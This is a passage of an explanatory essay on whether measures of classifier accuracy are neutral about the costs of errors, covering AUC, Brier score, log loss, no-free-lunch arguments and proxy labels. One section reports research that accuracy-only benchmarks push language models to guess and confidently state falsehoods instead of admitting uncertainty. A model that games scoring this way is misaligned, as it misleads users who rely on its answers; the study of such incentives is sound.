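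The guarantee only compares an omnipredictor with a given set of models, so the omnipredictor can be poor if every model in the set is poor. The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same population as the training data. The original version covers only losses that depend on the action and the outcome, so it doesn't account for the same mistake hurting one patient more than another. Within these limits, the guarantee supports Jeffrey's division of labour, since developers can do their part well without knowing what users care about.

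### How judges and doctors use scores

The division of labour also depends on the users, who may ignore a score or follow it without thinking. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider a risk assessment before they set bail. The judges didn't simply follow the assessments. The law changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more defendants, and over time they went back to their old habits.

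In the working paper *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018), Bo Cowgill found that risk scores had more influence on judges in Broward County, Florida. Judges there saw COMPAS scores, which the software sorts into low, medium and high risk. Defendants just above a boundary between two categories spent longer in jail before trial than very similar defendants just below it. The boundaries therefore worked partly as decision thresholds, although the categories were only supposed to inform the judges' decisions.

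Experiments also differ on whether radiologists give algorithms too much weight or too little. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed 27 radiologists a suggested category for each mammogram and told them it came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time, compared with about four times in five when it was right. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave radiologists an algorithm's probabilities for chest X-rays. The radiologists gave the probabilities too little weight relative to their own judgement, and on average their diagnoses didn't improve.

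The two experiments differed in too many other ways to show that doctors defer to categories and discount probabilities. Cowgill's result is more directly relevant to developers, because it comes from comparing similar defendants in the same court. A developer who knows that judges respond to the line between "low" and "medium" can't say that the decision belongs entirely to the judge. Someone at the company chose where to put that line, and some defendants stayed in jail longer because of it.

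## Whether any measure of accuracy is neutral about the cost of errors

A developer who leaves every threshold to the users still has to choose which model to give them. Developers usually score the candidates on test cases and release the one that does best. Researchers have invented many scores, and the top model can differ from one score to another. A developer who wanted to stay out of disputes about how bad the errors are would need a score that doesn't depend on any assumption about that.

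### Accuracy and equal costs

Accuracy does not meet that condition. Each false positive and each false negative lowers it by the same amount, so ranking rules by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by total cost at a cost ratio of 1. Flores and colleagues put this as an equation. If every error of either kind costs half a unit, then

**accuracy = 1 − 2 × average cost per case**

This is why never flagging anyone scored 98.00% in the screening example. Compared with that rule, each ill person a clinic flags removes one error and each healthy person it flags adds one, so flagging improves accuracy only if more than half of the people flagged are ill. The middle rule flags 650 people, of whom 160 are ill, so it is less accurate than flagging no one. Judged by accuracy, any screening programme that mostly recalls healthy people is worse than no programme.

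Counting both kinds of error as equally harmful can also have odd implications when correct labels lead to harm too. Flores and colleagues discuss prostate cancer, where a missed cancer may kill the patient and treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. Men who have cancer risk the same side effect from treatment as men who don't. The extra harm of missing a cancer is therefore the harm of death minus that of the side effect, while the extra harm of treating a healthy man is that of the side effect alone. These are equal only if erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death, and many patients would disagree that it is.

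When a condition is rare, a common alternative to plain accuracy is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of ill people flagged and the share of healthy people cleared. In the screening example it is 50% for never flagging, 74.5% for the strict rule and 87.5% for both the middle and the loose rule. The last two tie because balanced accuracy counts one missed case as much as 49 false alarms, and at that ratio their errors are equally bad in total. The ratio is 49 because there are 49 healthy people for every ill one. If the condition were half as common, a missed case would count as much as 99 false alarms, although the illness would be no worse for anyone who had it.

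In *Measuring classifier performance*, the statistician David Hand (2009) describes two popular weightings: equal costs, and costs inversely proportional to the size of each group. He thinks researchers choose them "simply on grounds of convenience", and that they are almost certainly inappropriate.

### The area under the ROC curve

Many researchers try to avoid choosing a cost ratio by looking at all thresholds together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of ill people the model flags against the share of healthy people it flags at every threshold. The screening algorithm's curve passes through 50% of ill people and 1% of healthy people at the strict rule, 80% and 5% at the middle rule, and 95% and 20% at the loose rule. The area under the curve, or AUC, is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. It equals the probability that a randomly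 chosen ill person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. The screening algorithm's AUC is 0.94.

Hand proved that the AUC has a built-in assumption about the costs of errors, and that this assumption can differ from one model to the next. He grants that the AUC looks objective. The user chooses no settings, so everyone with the same scores and outcomes gets the same number.

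Hand's proof starts from a sensible way to compare models when nobody knows the cost ratio. For each possible ratio, one finds the threshold that minimizes a model's total cost, then averages these minimum costs over all the ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ratios. Hand showed that the AUC is equivalent to such an average, with weights that come from the model's own scores. If the model is calibrated, the ratio for which 2% is the best threshold gets a weight equal to the share of people to whom the model gives a 2% probability.

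Suppose the clinic is also considering a rival algorithm that sorts the same 10,000 people into only two groups. One has 500 people, 160 of them ill, and the other has 9,500 people, 40 of them ill.

| Algorithm | Cost ratios that the AUC implies, with their weights | AUC | Lowest total cost at ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 784 (78.5%), 49 (15%), 6.5 (4.5%), 0.98 (2%) | 0.94 | 890 |
| Rival | 237 (95%), 2.1 (5%) | 0.88 | 740 |

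The original algorithm has the larger AUC, but the rival would be better for a clinic with a cost ratio of 10, or any ratio from about 4 to 54. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it puts most of its weight on much higher ratios. It also weights the ratios differently for each algorithm, which Hand compares to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height. How bad it is to miss an illness depends on the illness, not on which software the clinic tries.

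Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the trouble comes from one of Hand's assumptions. Hand supposed that users always pick the best threshold for their costs. Flach and colleagues think this is too optimistic, since the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They supposed instead that someone picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, while the costs vary evenly and independently of that choice. With ill and healthy people given equal total weight, the result is

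**expected loss = (1 − AUC) / 2 + 1/4**

The weights are now the same for every model, so the incoherence disappears. But even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the randomly chosen thresholds are bad. Random thresholds are a strange assumption for a clinic that has a calibrated model and knows its own cost ratio. The reply shows that the AUC can be a coherent measure of cost if thresholds are chosen at random, which careful users would try to avoid.

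Flach and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that nobody disputes the AUC as a measure of ranking. The AUC is the probability that an ill person outscores a healthy one, which is a fact about the model and doesn't depend on the costs of errors. The problem arises when somebody uses the AUC to predict how good the clinic's decisions will be.

Ranking matters most when the number of places is limited. Flores and colleagues recommend the AUC for cases where an organisation will fill a fixed number of places but doesn't yet know how many. If every number of places from none to 10,000 were equally likely, the clinic would on average find 93% of the ill people with the original algorithm and 87% with the rival. But real clinics don't have as many as 9,000 follow-up appointments, and with 500 the rival would find 160 ill people and the original about 140.

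Hand's alternative, the H measure, removes the inconsistency between models by using the same cost weights for all of them, but someone still has to choose the weights. Hand recommended that researchers with views about the costs supply their own weights, and he proposed a default for everyone else that peaks at equal costs. Flach and colleagues objected that this default was no less arbitrary than an even spread. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012) later proposed a different default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*.

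### What a proper scoring rule averages

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. For that, forecasters use proper scoring rules, which grade probabilities so that reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. The absolute gap between the reported probability and the outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If a patient has a 10% chance of being ill, an honest report of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, while a false report of 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.10. Squaring the gap makes the honest report score better, with an expected penalty of 0.09 compared with 0.10 for the false one. The average squared gap is called the Brier score.

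Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected proper scoring rules to decisions. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, state the connection in general form: every proper scoring rule is a weighted mixture of the losses that people with different cost ratios would suffer.

To see how this works, imagine one user for every threshold t between 0 and 1. A false positive costs this user t and a false negative costs 1 − t, which by the formula from the screening example makes t the right threshold. Now suppose a model gives an event the probability x, and the event happens. Every user whose threshold is above x has failed to act and pays 1 − t. If the event doesn't happen, every user whose threshold is below x has acted needlessly and pays t. With a weight w(t) on each user, the totals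 are

**event happens: ∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from x to 1**

**event does not happen: ∫ t w(t) dt, from 0 to x**

If every user has a weight of 2, the totals are (1 − x)² and x², the two possible penalties in the Brier score. If each user instead has a weight of 1 / (t(1 − t)), the totals are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), the penalties in log loss, which is the scoring rule developers most often use to train classifiers and language models. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof of Schervish's result and extends it to estimates of quantities, which would include centimetres of rain as well as the chance of rain.

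The table compares how much weight each measure puts on three cost ratios, relative to its weight on a ratio of 1.

| Measure | Ratio 1 (threshold 50%) | Ratio 10 (threshold 9.1%) | Ratio 100 (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All the weight | None | None |
| H measure, 2009 default | 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log loss | 1 | 3.0 | 25.5 |

The Brier score's weights are even only on the threshold scale, where equal ranges get equal weight. Half the weight therefore lies above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a missed case, and only about a tenth lies on cost ratios above 10, where a missed case is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss, as Flores and colleagues show, spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios from 1 to 10 get as much weight as those from 10 to 100. Somebody who knows nothing about the costs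 could defend either measure as treating all possibilities alike.

### Two models that change places

The difference between the weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose models P and Q forecast ten events, all of which happen. P gives each event a probability of 0.65, while Q gives nine of them 0.99 and the tenth 0.01.

| Model | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1225 | 0.431 |
| Q | 0.098 | 0.470 |

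Lower is better on both measures, so Q scores better on the Brier score and P on log loss. Both rules are proper and both calculations are correct. The results differ because the two measures weight users' thresholds differently. Anyone who acts at a threshold between 1% and 65% misses no events by following P and one by following Q. If the threshold is between 65% and 99%, following P misses all ten events, while following Q still misses only one. The Brier score gives P an advantage of 0.086 in the lower range and Q an advantage of 0.110 in the higher range. Log loss puts more weight on thresholds near 1%, so P's advantage becomes 0.417 and Q's 0.379.

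A clinic that thinks a missed illness is at least as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 50% or lower. P is never worse than Q at those thresholds, so the clinic can simply choose P. Q's lead on the Brier score comes entirely from users who think a false alarm is almost twice as bad as a missed event, or worse.

Such reversals happen only between imperfect models, because a model that gave the true probabilities would have the best expected score under every proper rule. The choice of weights also makes no difference if one model is at least as good as another at every threshold, and a developer who finds such a model can recommend it without any view about the cost of errors. But this may be uncommon. Hand cites a 1998 study that compared various classifiers on ten datasets and found one that was best at every threshold on only one of the ten.

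When no model is best at every threshold, the developer can at least leave out the thresholds that no user would choose. Flores and colleagues developed versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a stated range, and tested them on four models that predict breast cancer. Doctors use such predictions to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Different authorities recommend offering it at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, so the plausible cost ratios run from about 32 to 59. One model, whose training was adjusted for a threshold of 2%, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others, but it ranked first over the range from 1.66% to 3%, with an average cost about 18% below theirs.

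This result comes from one dataset, and it differs from the image experiments of Autor and colleagues, in which building the costs of errors into training usually made models worse. But it shows that an evaluator who averages over every threshold can reject the model that would serve these patients best. The evaluator still needs a source for the range of thresholds, which here was medical guidelines whose writers had weighed the drug's side effects against the cancers it prevents.

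### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues also examined which measures researchers use. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, pick out those with yes-or-no classifiers and record how the researchers evaluated those classifiers. The conferences were the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML); FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency; and CHIL, which covers machine learning in health.

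| Measure | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | not the leading measure | not the leading measure | 78.8% |

Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of the papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML. A check with a stronger language model showed the same general pattern, and Flores and colleagues also checked a handful of papers by hand. They consider the low use of these rules a serious mismatch, because in most of the uses they have in mind, someone decides about each case separately and doesn't know the exact threshold in advance. For those uses, they recommend a scoring rule over a suitable range of thresholds.

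The counts show that measures with doubtful cost assumptions are widespread, even at a conference about fairness, but not that the researchers believe all errors are equally bad. Many of these papers compare methods on public test cases and involve no decisions about anyone, and a paper that reports accuracy may also report other measures. The review did not examine whether hospitals and courts choose their software by the same measures, which would be more worrying.

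### Grading "I don't know"

Language models raise the same problem in a different form, because they can decline to answer. Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even if a model's best guess at somebody's birthday has only a 5% chance of being right, guessing can gain a point and can't lose one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods confidently, since developers select and adjust models to do well on such tests. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit.

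Accuracy therefore weighs errors differently here than it does in screening. A clinic's classifier must return a positive or negative result, and accuracy counts false positives and false negatives as equally bad. When a system can also give no answer, accuracy counts a wrong answer as no worse than a missing one.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the question and to subtract t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" scores zero. A model whose probability of being right is p then expects to score

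**p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)**

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. This is the clinic's threshold formula again, with a wrong answer in place of a false alarm and a withheld correct answer in place of a missed case. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure should answer in some of these tests and stay silent in others.

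| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering when 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the penalty matters. It tested four models on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple precaution in which each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the average score per question for both conditions.

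| Model | Accuracy, without → with | One point off for errors, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The precaution lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their scores when each error lost a point. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so the precaution raises its score if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of a point. Gemini 3 Pro needs the largest penalty, a little over half a point. Someone who defends accuracy as the measure for these models has to hold that a confident falsehood is less than half as bad as a correct answer is good.

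Some newer tests penalize errors. The 2026 paper describes a "net score" that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues think this is arguably better than a confidence threshold of zero but not right everywhere. For example, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the number of people a lift can carry.

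Their solution resembles Jeffrey's division of labour. If the question states the penalty, a tester can run the same model at several penalties and publish all the results, and a good model will adjust to each. At penalties of 3 and 9, the four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how sure it should be, so the developer has to build in some level of caution for them.

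### A weighting that nobody chose for its ethics

People can rank models by accuracy without having judged the two errors to be equally bad. The strict screening rule suits a range of cost ratios, so nobody could tell from a designer's choice of that rule which ratio, if any, the designer believed in.

In Ward's terms, the weighting a measure implies need not be the reason a person chose it, or a reason that justifies the choice. People adopt a measure because earlier papers used it, because it is easy to compute, or because it makes results comparable. Kalai and colleagues, for example, write that the ideal penalty might reflect the harm a wrong answer would do, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the use and the user. They argue that graders can be objective even if the stated thresholds are "somewhat arbitrary or even random". A tester who chose the penalty at random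 would determine how heavily falsehoods count without holding any moral view about them.

The mathematics therefore shows that a single score cannot rank imperfect models without weighting their errors, at least when people read the ranking as advice about decisions. It does not prove that every such weighting is an ethical judgement, but it does make the ethical question more precise. A hospital that chooses its software by AUC has relied on particular cost ratios, and a patient can ask why those are the right ones.

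### Accuracy for its own sake

A defender of neutrality could still look for a reason based only on truth to prefer one set of weights. Accuracy-first epistemology, a branch of philosophy, offers one. Its supporters use "accuracy" to mean how close a person's degrees of belief, or credences, are to the truth. The ideal is 100% confidence in everything true and 0% in everything false. In *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), Richard Pettigrew treats accuracy as the fundamental good for credences and tries to derive the rules of rational belief from it.

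The central argument shows why credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it will rain and also 60% confident that it won't. Whether or not it rains, one credence is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6, for a total squared error of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. With 50% for each, the total would be 0.50, so the incoherent credences are further from the truth in either case. Joyce (2009) contrasts this with older, pragmatic arguments, according to which people with such credences are liable to make self-defeating choices. The argument from closeness to the truth doesn't depend on choices or on the consequences of errors.

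The result also doesn't depend on squared error. Log loss leads to the same conclusion in the rain example, with totals of 1.43 and 1.39. *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, gives general conditions under which other strictly proper rules can replace squared error. This part of the theory is neutral about the cost of errors, since it holds under many different weightings of them.

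Comparing two coherent but imperfect forecasters is harder, as models P and Q show. Pettigrew defends the Brier score for this purpose, partly by arguing that the distance between two sets of credences should be the same in both directions. Reporting 10% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score, and so does reporting 50% when the true probability is 10%. With log loss, the first mistake adds 0.51 and the second adds 0.37. Among proper scoring rules of the kind Schervish described, only those with even weights have this symmetry. If any measure of closeness to the truth must be symmetric in this way, the Brier score's weights have an epistemic justification, and someone could use them without judging any error to be worse for anybody.

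But a truth-seeker may not have to accept the symmetry. Someone might reasonably think that near-certainty in a falsehood is a much worse failure than excessive doubt, and log loss fits that attitude better. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler raise a deeper objection in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*. In ordinary decision theory, the numbers that measure how good an outcome is come from people's preferences, for example between a sure prize and a gamble. Accuracy-first philosophers insist that epistemic value is distinct from what anyone prefers. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler argue that this removes the usual grounds for measuring epistemic value in numbers, and without numbers there are no expected scores to compare.

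Schervish's theorem suggests that the weights could come from the decisions a person expects to face. Some philosophers value a credence by how useful it would be to someone who doesn't yet know which decisions those will be. This supplies the weights, but it gives up the idea that accuracy is a purely epistemic good, which Pettigrew would not do. Yet even if his case for the Brier score succeeds, a doctor deciding whom to offer tamoxifen has good reason to use the model that the Brier score ranked last, because that model had the lowest average loss at the risk levels where doctors make that decision.

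## Whether accuracy alone can settle which model to build

Suppose a clinic and its developer have agreed how to weigh a model's errors. The developer can score models only on people whose health the clinic already knows, but the clinic wants predictions about people it hasn't seen yet. The developer therefore has to assume something about how the two groups resemble each other. Some philosophers argue that accuracy can't supply this assumption, so other values must help decide which model to build, well before anyone sets a threshold.

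### Many models fit the same data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate what philosophers call underdetermination, where the evidence is compatible with several conclusions that disagree about new cases. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose somebody has tried six kinds, disliked them all, and wants to know whether the other two are tasty. Each could be tasty or not, so there are four possibilities, and all of them fit the six past bowls perfectly. Similarly, many models can agree on all 10,000 people in a clinic's records and disagree about the next one.

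The table compares someone who expects the pattern to continue with someone who expects it to reverse.

| Truth about the two untried kinds | Accuracy of predicting "bad" for both | Accuracy of predicting "tasty" for both |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 100% | 0% |
| Only the first is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Only the second is tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Both are tasty | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

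The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in several versions in the 1990s, generalises the bottom row. All methods of learning from data have the same average accuracy on unseen cases, no better than guessing, if the average covers every way the world could be and gives each equal weight. Wolpert concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". On his reading, developers who keep the model that does best on test cases would be equally justified in keeping the one that does worst.

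This conclusion depends on treating all 256 ways of labelling the eight kinds as equally likely. Each untried bowl then has an even chance of either label, whatever the bowls already tried turned out to be. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible.

We could also treat the possibilities alike by assuming that every number of tasty kinds, from zero to eight, is equally likely, and that for each number, every combination of kinds is equally likely. After six bad bowls, each untried kind has a 1 in 8 chance of being tasty, so predicting "bad" is right 87.5% of the time on average. Both assumptions sound impartial, but learning is easy under this one and impossible under the earlier one.

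Sterkenburg and Grünwald think a weaker result survives. For any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. So no method works everywhere, and a developer needs some assumption about the cases at hand. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, likewise argues that machine learning has to draw on concepts or theory before it can infer anything. Where a developer's assumptions may come from remains in dispute.

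### Dotan's argument from the theorem

Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, argues that the natural source is non-epistemic values. The argument has three steps.

1. If we assume nothing about a problem, all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy, so accuracy can't favour one of them.
2. People prize other epistemic values, such as simplicity, because they are supposed to lead to the truth. If accuracy can't favour any hypothesis, it can't show that simple hypotheses are better either.
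3. Non-epistemic values are therefore the natural way to fill the gap.

An argument from a theorem would have a big advantage over many earlier arguments, which relied on examples from practical or politically charged fields, such as environmental science. Critics could reply that the scientists in those examples were merely imperfect, or that values matter only in such fields. Dotan explains in an earlier conference abstract, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, that the theorem avoids both replies because it covers every learning algorithm, regardless of the subject or user.

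The first step, as Dotan states it, relies on counting all possibilities equally, but Sterkenburg points out that Dotan needs only the weaker result that data can't favour a hypothesis without further assumptions. The more serious problem is that the argument overlooks an obvious source of assumptions, our existing beliefs about the world. Someone who knows that a bad smell usually means the milk has turned has a reason to expect a smelly bowl to taste bad, and that reason doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

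A sceptic could ask what justifies the belief about milk. Any answer will rely on past experience, and so on the further assumption that the future will resemble the past. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify this assumption without circular reasoning. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume was right, our assumptions have no ultimate justification, and non-epistemic values can't provide one, because if they could, they would have solved Hume's problem.

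Someone who hates wasting food can have a reason to try a bowl that has a 50% chance of being tasty. Their dislike of waste affects the cost ratio but doesn't change the 50% chance.

### Whether epistemic values are separate from other values

Johnson also starts from underdetermination but doesn't rely on the theorem. Johnson accepts that people bridge the gap between data and conclusions with canons such as Kuhn's list of epistemic values, but denies that anyone can cleanly separate these from social and political values. The argument adapts work by the philosopher Helen Longino, who in 1995 compared Kuhn's list with one she drew from feminist philosophy of science. Her list includes novelty where Kuhn's has consistency with accepted theories, and "ontological heterogeneity", a willingness to recognise many different kinds of thing, where his has simplicity.

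One of the two arguments Johnson finds in this comparison is about how people justify their choice of canon. A scientist might prefer novel theories because the accepted ones have helped keep women in an inferior position, which is a political reason. But Johnson, following Longino, holds that a scientist who prefers consistency with those theories also takes a political side, knowingly or not, by accepting things as they are. If people need political reasons to choose between the canons, neither canon is purely epistemic.

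The other argument is that a canon can absorb the values of the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping pill that American regulators approved in 1992. The clinical trials didn't consider that women and men on average process the drug differently, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many still had enough in their bodies the next morning to make driving dangerous. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a society that treats the male body as the standard.

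Engineers make a similar choice between a simple model with a fixed form and a more flexible one that allows for more differences between cases. Johnson expects that an engineer who has to explain why simplicity matters for a particular program will end up talking about the program's purpose and social setting.

The Ambien case is good evidence that a respectable scientific standard can conceal social assumptions, but weaker evidence that epistemic and social reasons can't be told apart. The assumption that one dose suited everybody was false, so a researcher who cared only about the truth would have had reason to test it. In Ward's terms, social values probably helped cause the mistake, but we can explain why it was a mistake without them. They matter more for deciding what to check, because no trial can look for differences between every pair of groups, and researchers choosing which ones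 to look for have to consider who would suffer if they missed one.

### How knowledge of the task fills the gap

In a reply to Dotan and Johnson, Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into assumptions about a particular subject and a general rule for learning from data. Developers can have epistemic reasons for both.

Sterkenburg borrows an example of a subject-specific assumption from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist finds that one sample of a salt forms crystals of a certain shape. The chemist believes from earlier work that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic shape, and so concludes that other samples of the salt will form the same crystals. This principle lets the chemist generalize from one sample to all the others, and the chemist relies on it because it seems to be true.

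The general rule in Sterkenburg's main example is empirical risk minimisation. The developer chooses a class of possible models, and the rule picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Learning theory provides a guarantee for this rule. In a standard version for a class of N models and n training cases, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most

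**√(2 × ln(2N/δ) / n)**

With 10,000 training cases and δ at 5%, the limit is 4.6 percentage points for a class of 1,000 models and 5.9 for a class of a million. But a class that could label the 10,000 cases in every possible way would have at least 2^10,000 models, and the limit would then be 118 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

The guarantee doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorem, because it only compares the chosen model with others in the same class. If every model in the class is bad, the rule will pick a bad one. But the guarantee does justify, on grounds of accuracy, choosing the model with the fewest training errors over the one with the most. It also gives developers a reason to keep the class small. This answers Dotan's second step, because the reason for preferring simplicity here is that it makes a guarantee of accuracy possible. However, the guarantee assumes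 that the training cases and the new cases come independently from the same source, which is often false in practice.

Sterkenburg shows how the two parts work together in a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. They trained it on postcodes from mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. The network had to label each 16-by-16-pixel image with a digit from 0 to 9. A network without built-in assumptions would have to learn separately that a stroke in one corner of the image is like the same stroke in another corner.

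LeCun and colleagues built what they knew about shapes into the connections of their network. They knew that people can recognise a shape by combining small local features, that a way of detecting a feature in one part of an image will probably work in other parts, and that a digit stays the same if it moves or bends slightly. The result was an early convolutional network, a design that researchers later used widely for images. Building in these facts greatly reduced how many numbers the network had to learn. LeCun and colleagues explained that a more limited network was more likely to generalise correctly, so their reasons for this part of the design were about accuracy.

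But knowledge of shapes didn't settle every design choice. Training needs a smooth loss function, so the team used squared error instead of the number of wrong labels. They also had to choose a formula for how each unit in the network responds to its inputs, and a range for the random starting values. Sterkenburg calls such choices "epistemically unforced", a phrase from the philosopher Wendy Parker, because the evidence doesn't single out one option as the best. The team made them partly for convenience and ease of computation, which are non-epistemic reasons.

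Sterkenburg therefore agrees with Johnson and Dotan that non-epistemic values enter the design of real algorithms, but rejects their general arguments for this. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with ethical and social values. In the digit case it seems quite different from them, because nobody has pointed to an ethical reason for preferring one set of random starting values to another. The case shows that designers need practical reasons, but it doesn't show that they need ethical ones.

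Ethical reasons may play a larger role in the decisions around the learning algorithm. Someone had to decide whether a machine should take over work done by people, and whether mail from Buffalo was representative enough to train the network. LeCun and colleagues noted that the network made errors on writing styles missing from its training data. Sterkenburg admits that these decisions can't be neatly separated from the design of the algorithm, since choosing a loss function, for example, is also part of defining the problem.

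Sterkenburg also sets aside the argument from inductive risk, while noting that philosophers generally consider it the strongest argument against the value-free ideal. Even if the reply to Dotan and Johnson succeeds completely, it does not address Johnson's comparison between the office light and the car.

### What the model is accurate about

A developer can measure accuracy only against recorded labels. In the digit case, the labels were the digits as people read them. For many other tasks, nobody has recorded what matters, so the developer uses a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies it.

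American health systems have used commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that affected millions of patients. It scored patients' risk by predicting the cost of their care, which stood in for how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

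Predicting the same label more accurately wouldn't have solved this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups of patients are equally ill, but the health system spends an average of $10,000 a year per patient on one group and $7,000 on the other. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second group lower. It will also get a perfect score when tested against recorded costs, because the records contain the same gap. To find the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues had to compare the model's scores with signs of illness.

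Choosing cost as the label was partly an epistemic failure. If the aim was to find the sickest patients, cost was a misleading measure of illness, and someone who cared only about measuring illness accurately would have objected. But accuracy can't determine the aim. An insurer preparing its budget has good reason to predict costs. A hospital with limited places might want to find the sickest patients or those who would benefit most from extra help, and these may be different people. A developer could build an accurate model for each purpose, but someone would still have to decide which purpose the program should serve.

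### What a benchmark score can show

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, ask what people may conclude from a model's score on a benchmark. They compare benchmarks to psychological tests. An employer who gives applicants an intelligence test directly learns only how they did on its questions, and needs further assumptions to infer how well they would do the job.

The most modest conclusion to draw from a model's test accuracy is that the model will do about as well on new cases from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka list sufficient conditions for this conclusion: the developers didn't use the test cases to build the model, the test cases are a random sample from that source, and there are enough of them. Researchers need more evidence to conclude that the model will do well on other benchmarks or on the task in general.

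Accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, supports some conclusions better than others. The lowest error rate in its annual competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues later collected new photographs by the same procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings also stayed much the same on several other sets of images. The benchmark was therefore a good guide to which designs were better, which is enough for researchers comparing methods. But it did not reliably predict how often a model would be wrong on other photographs, and the engineer in Johnson's car example needs to know the error rate on real roads.

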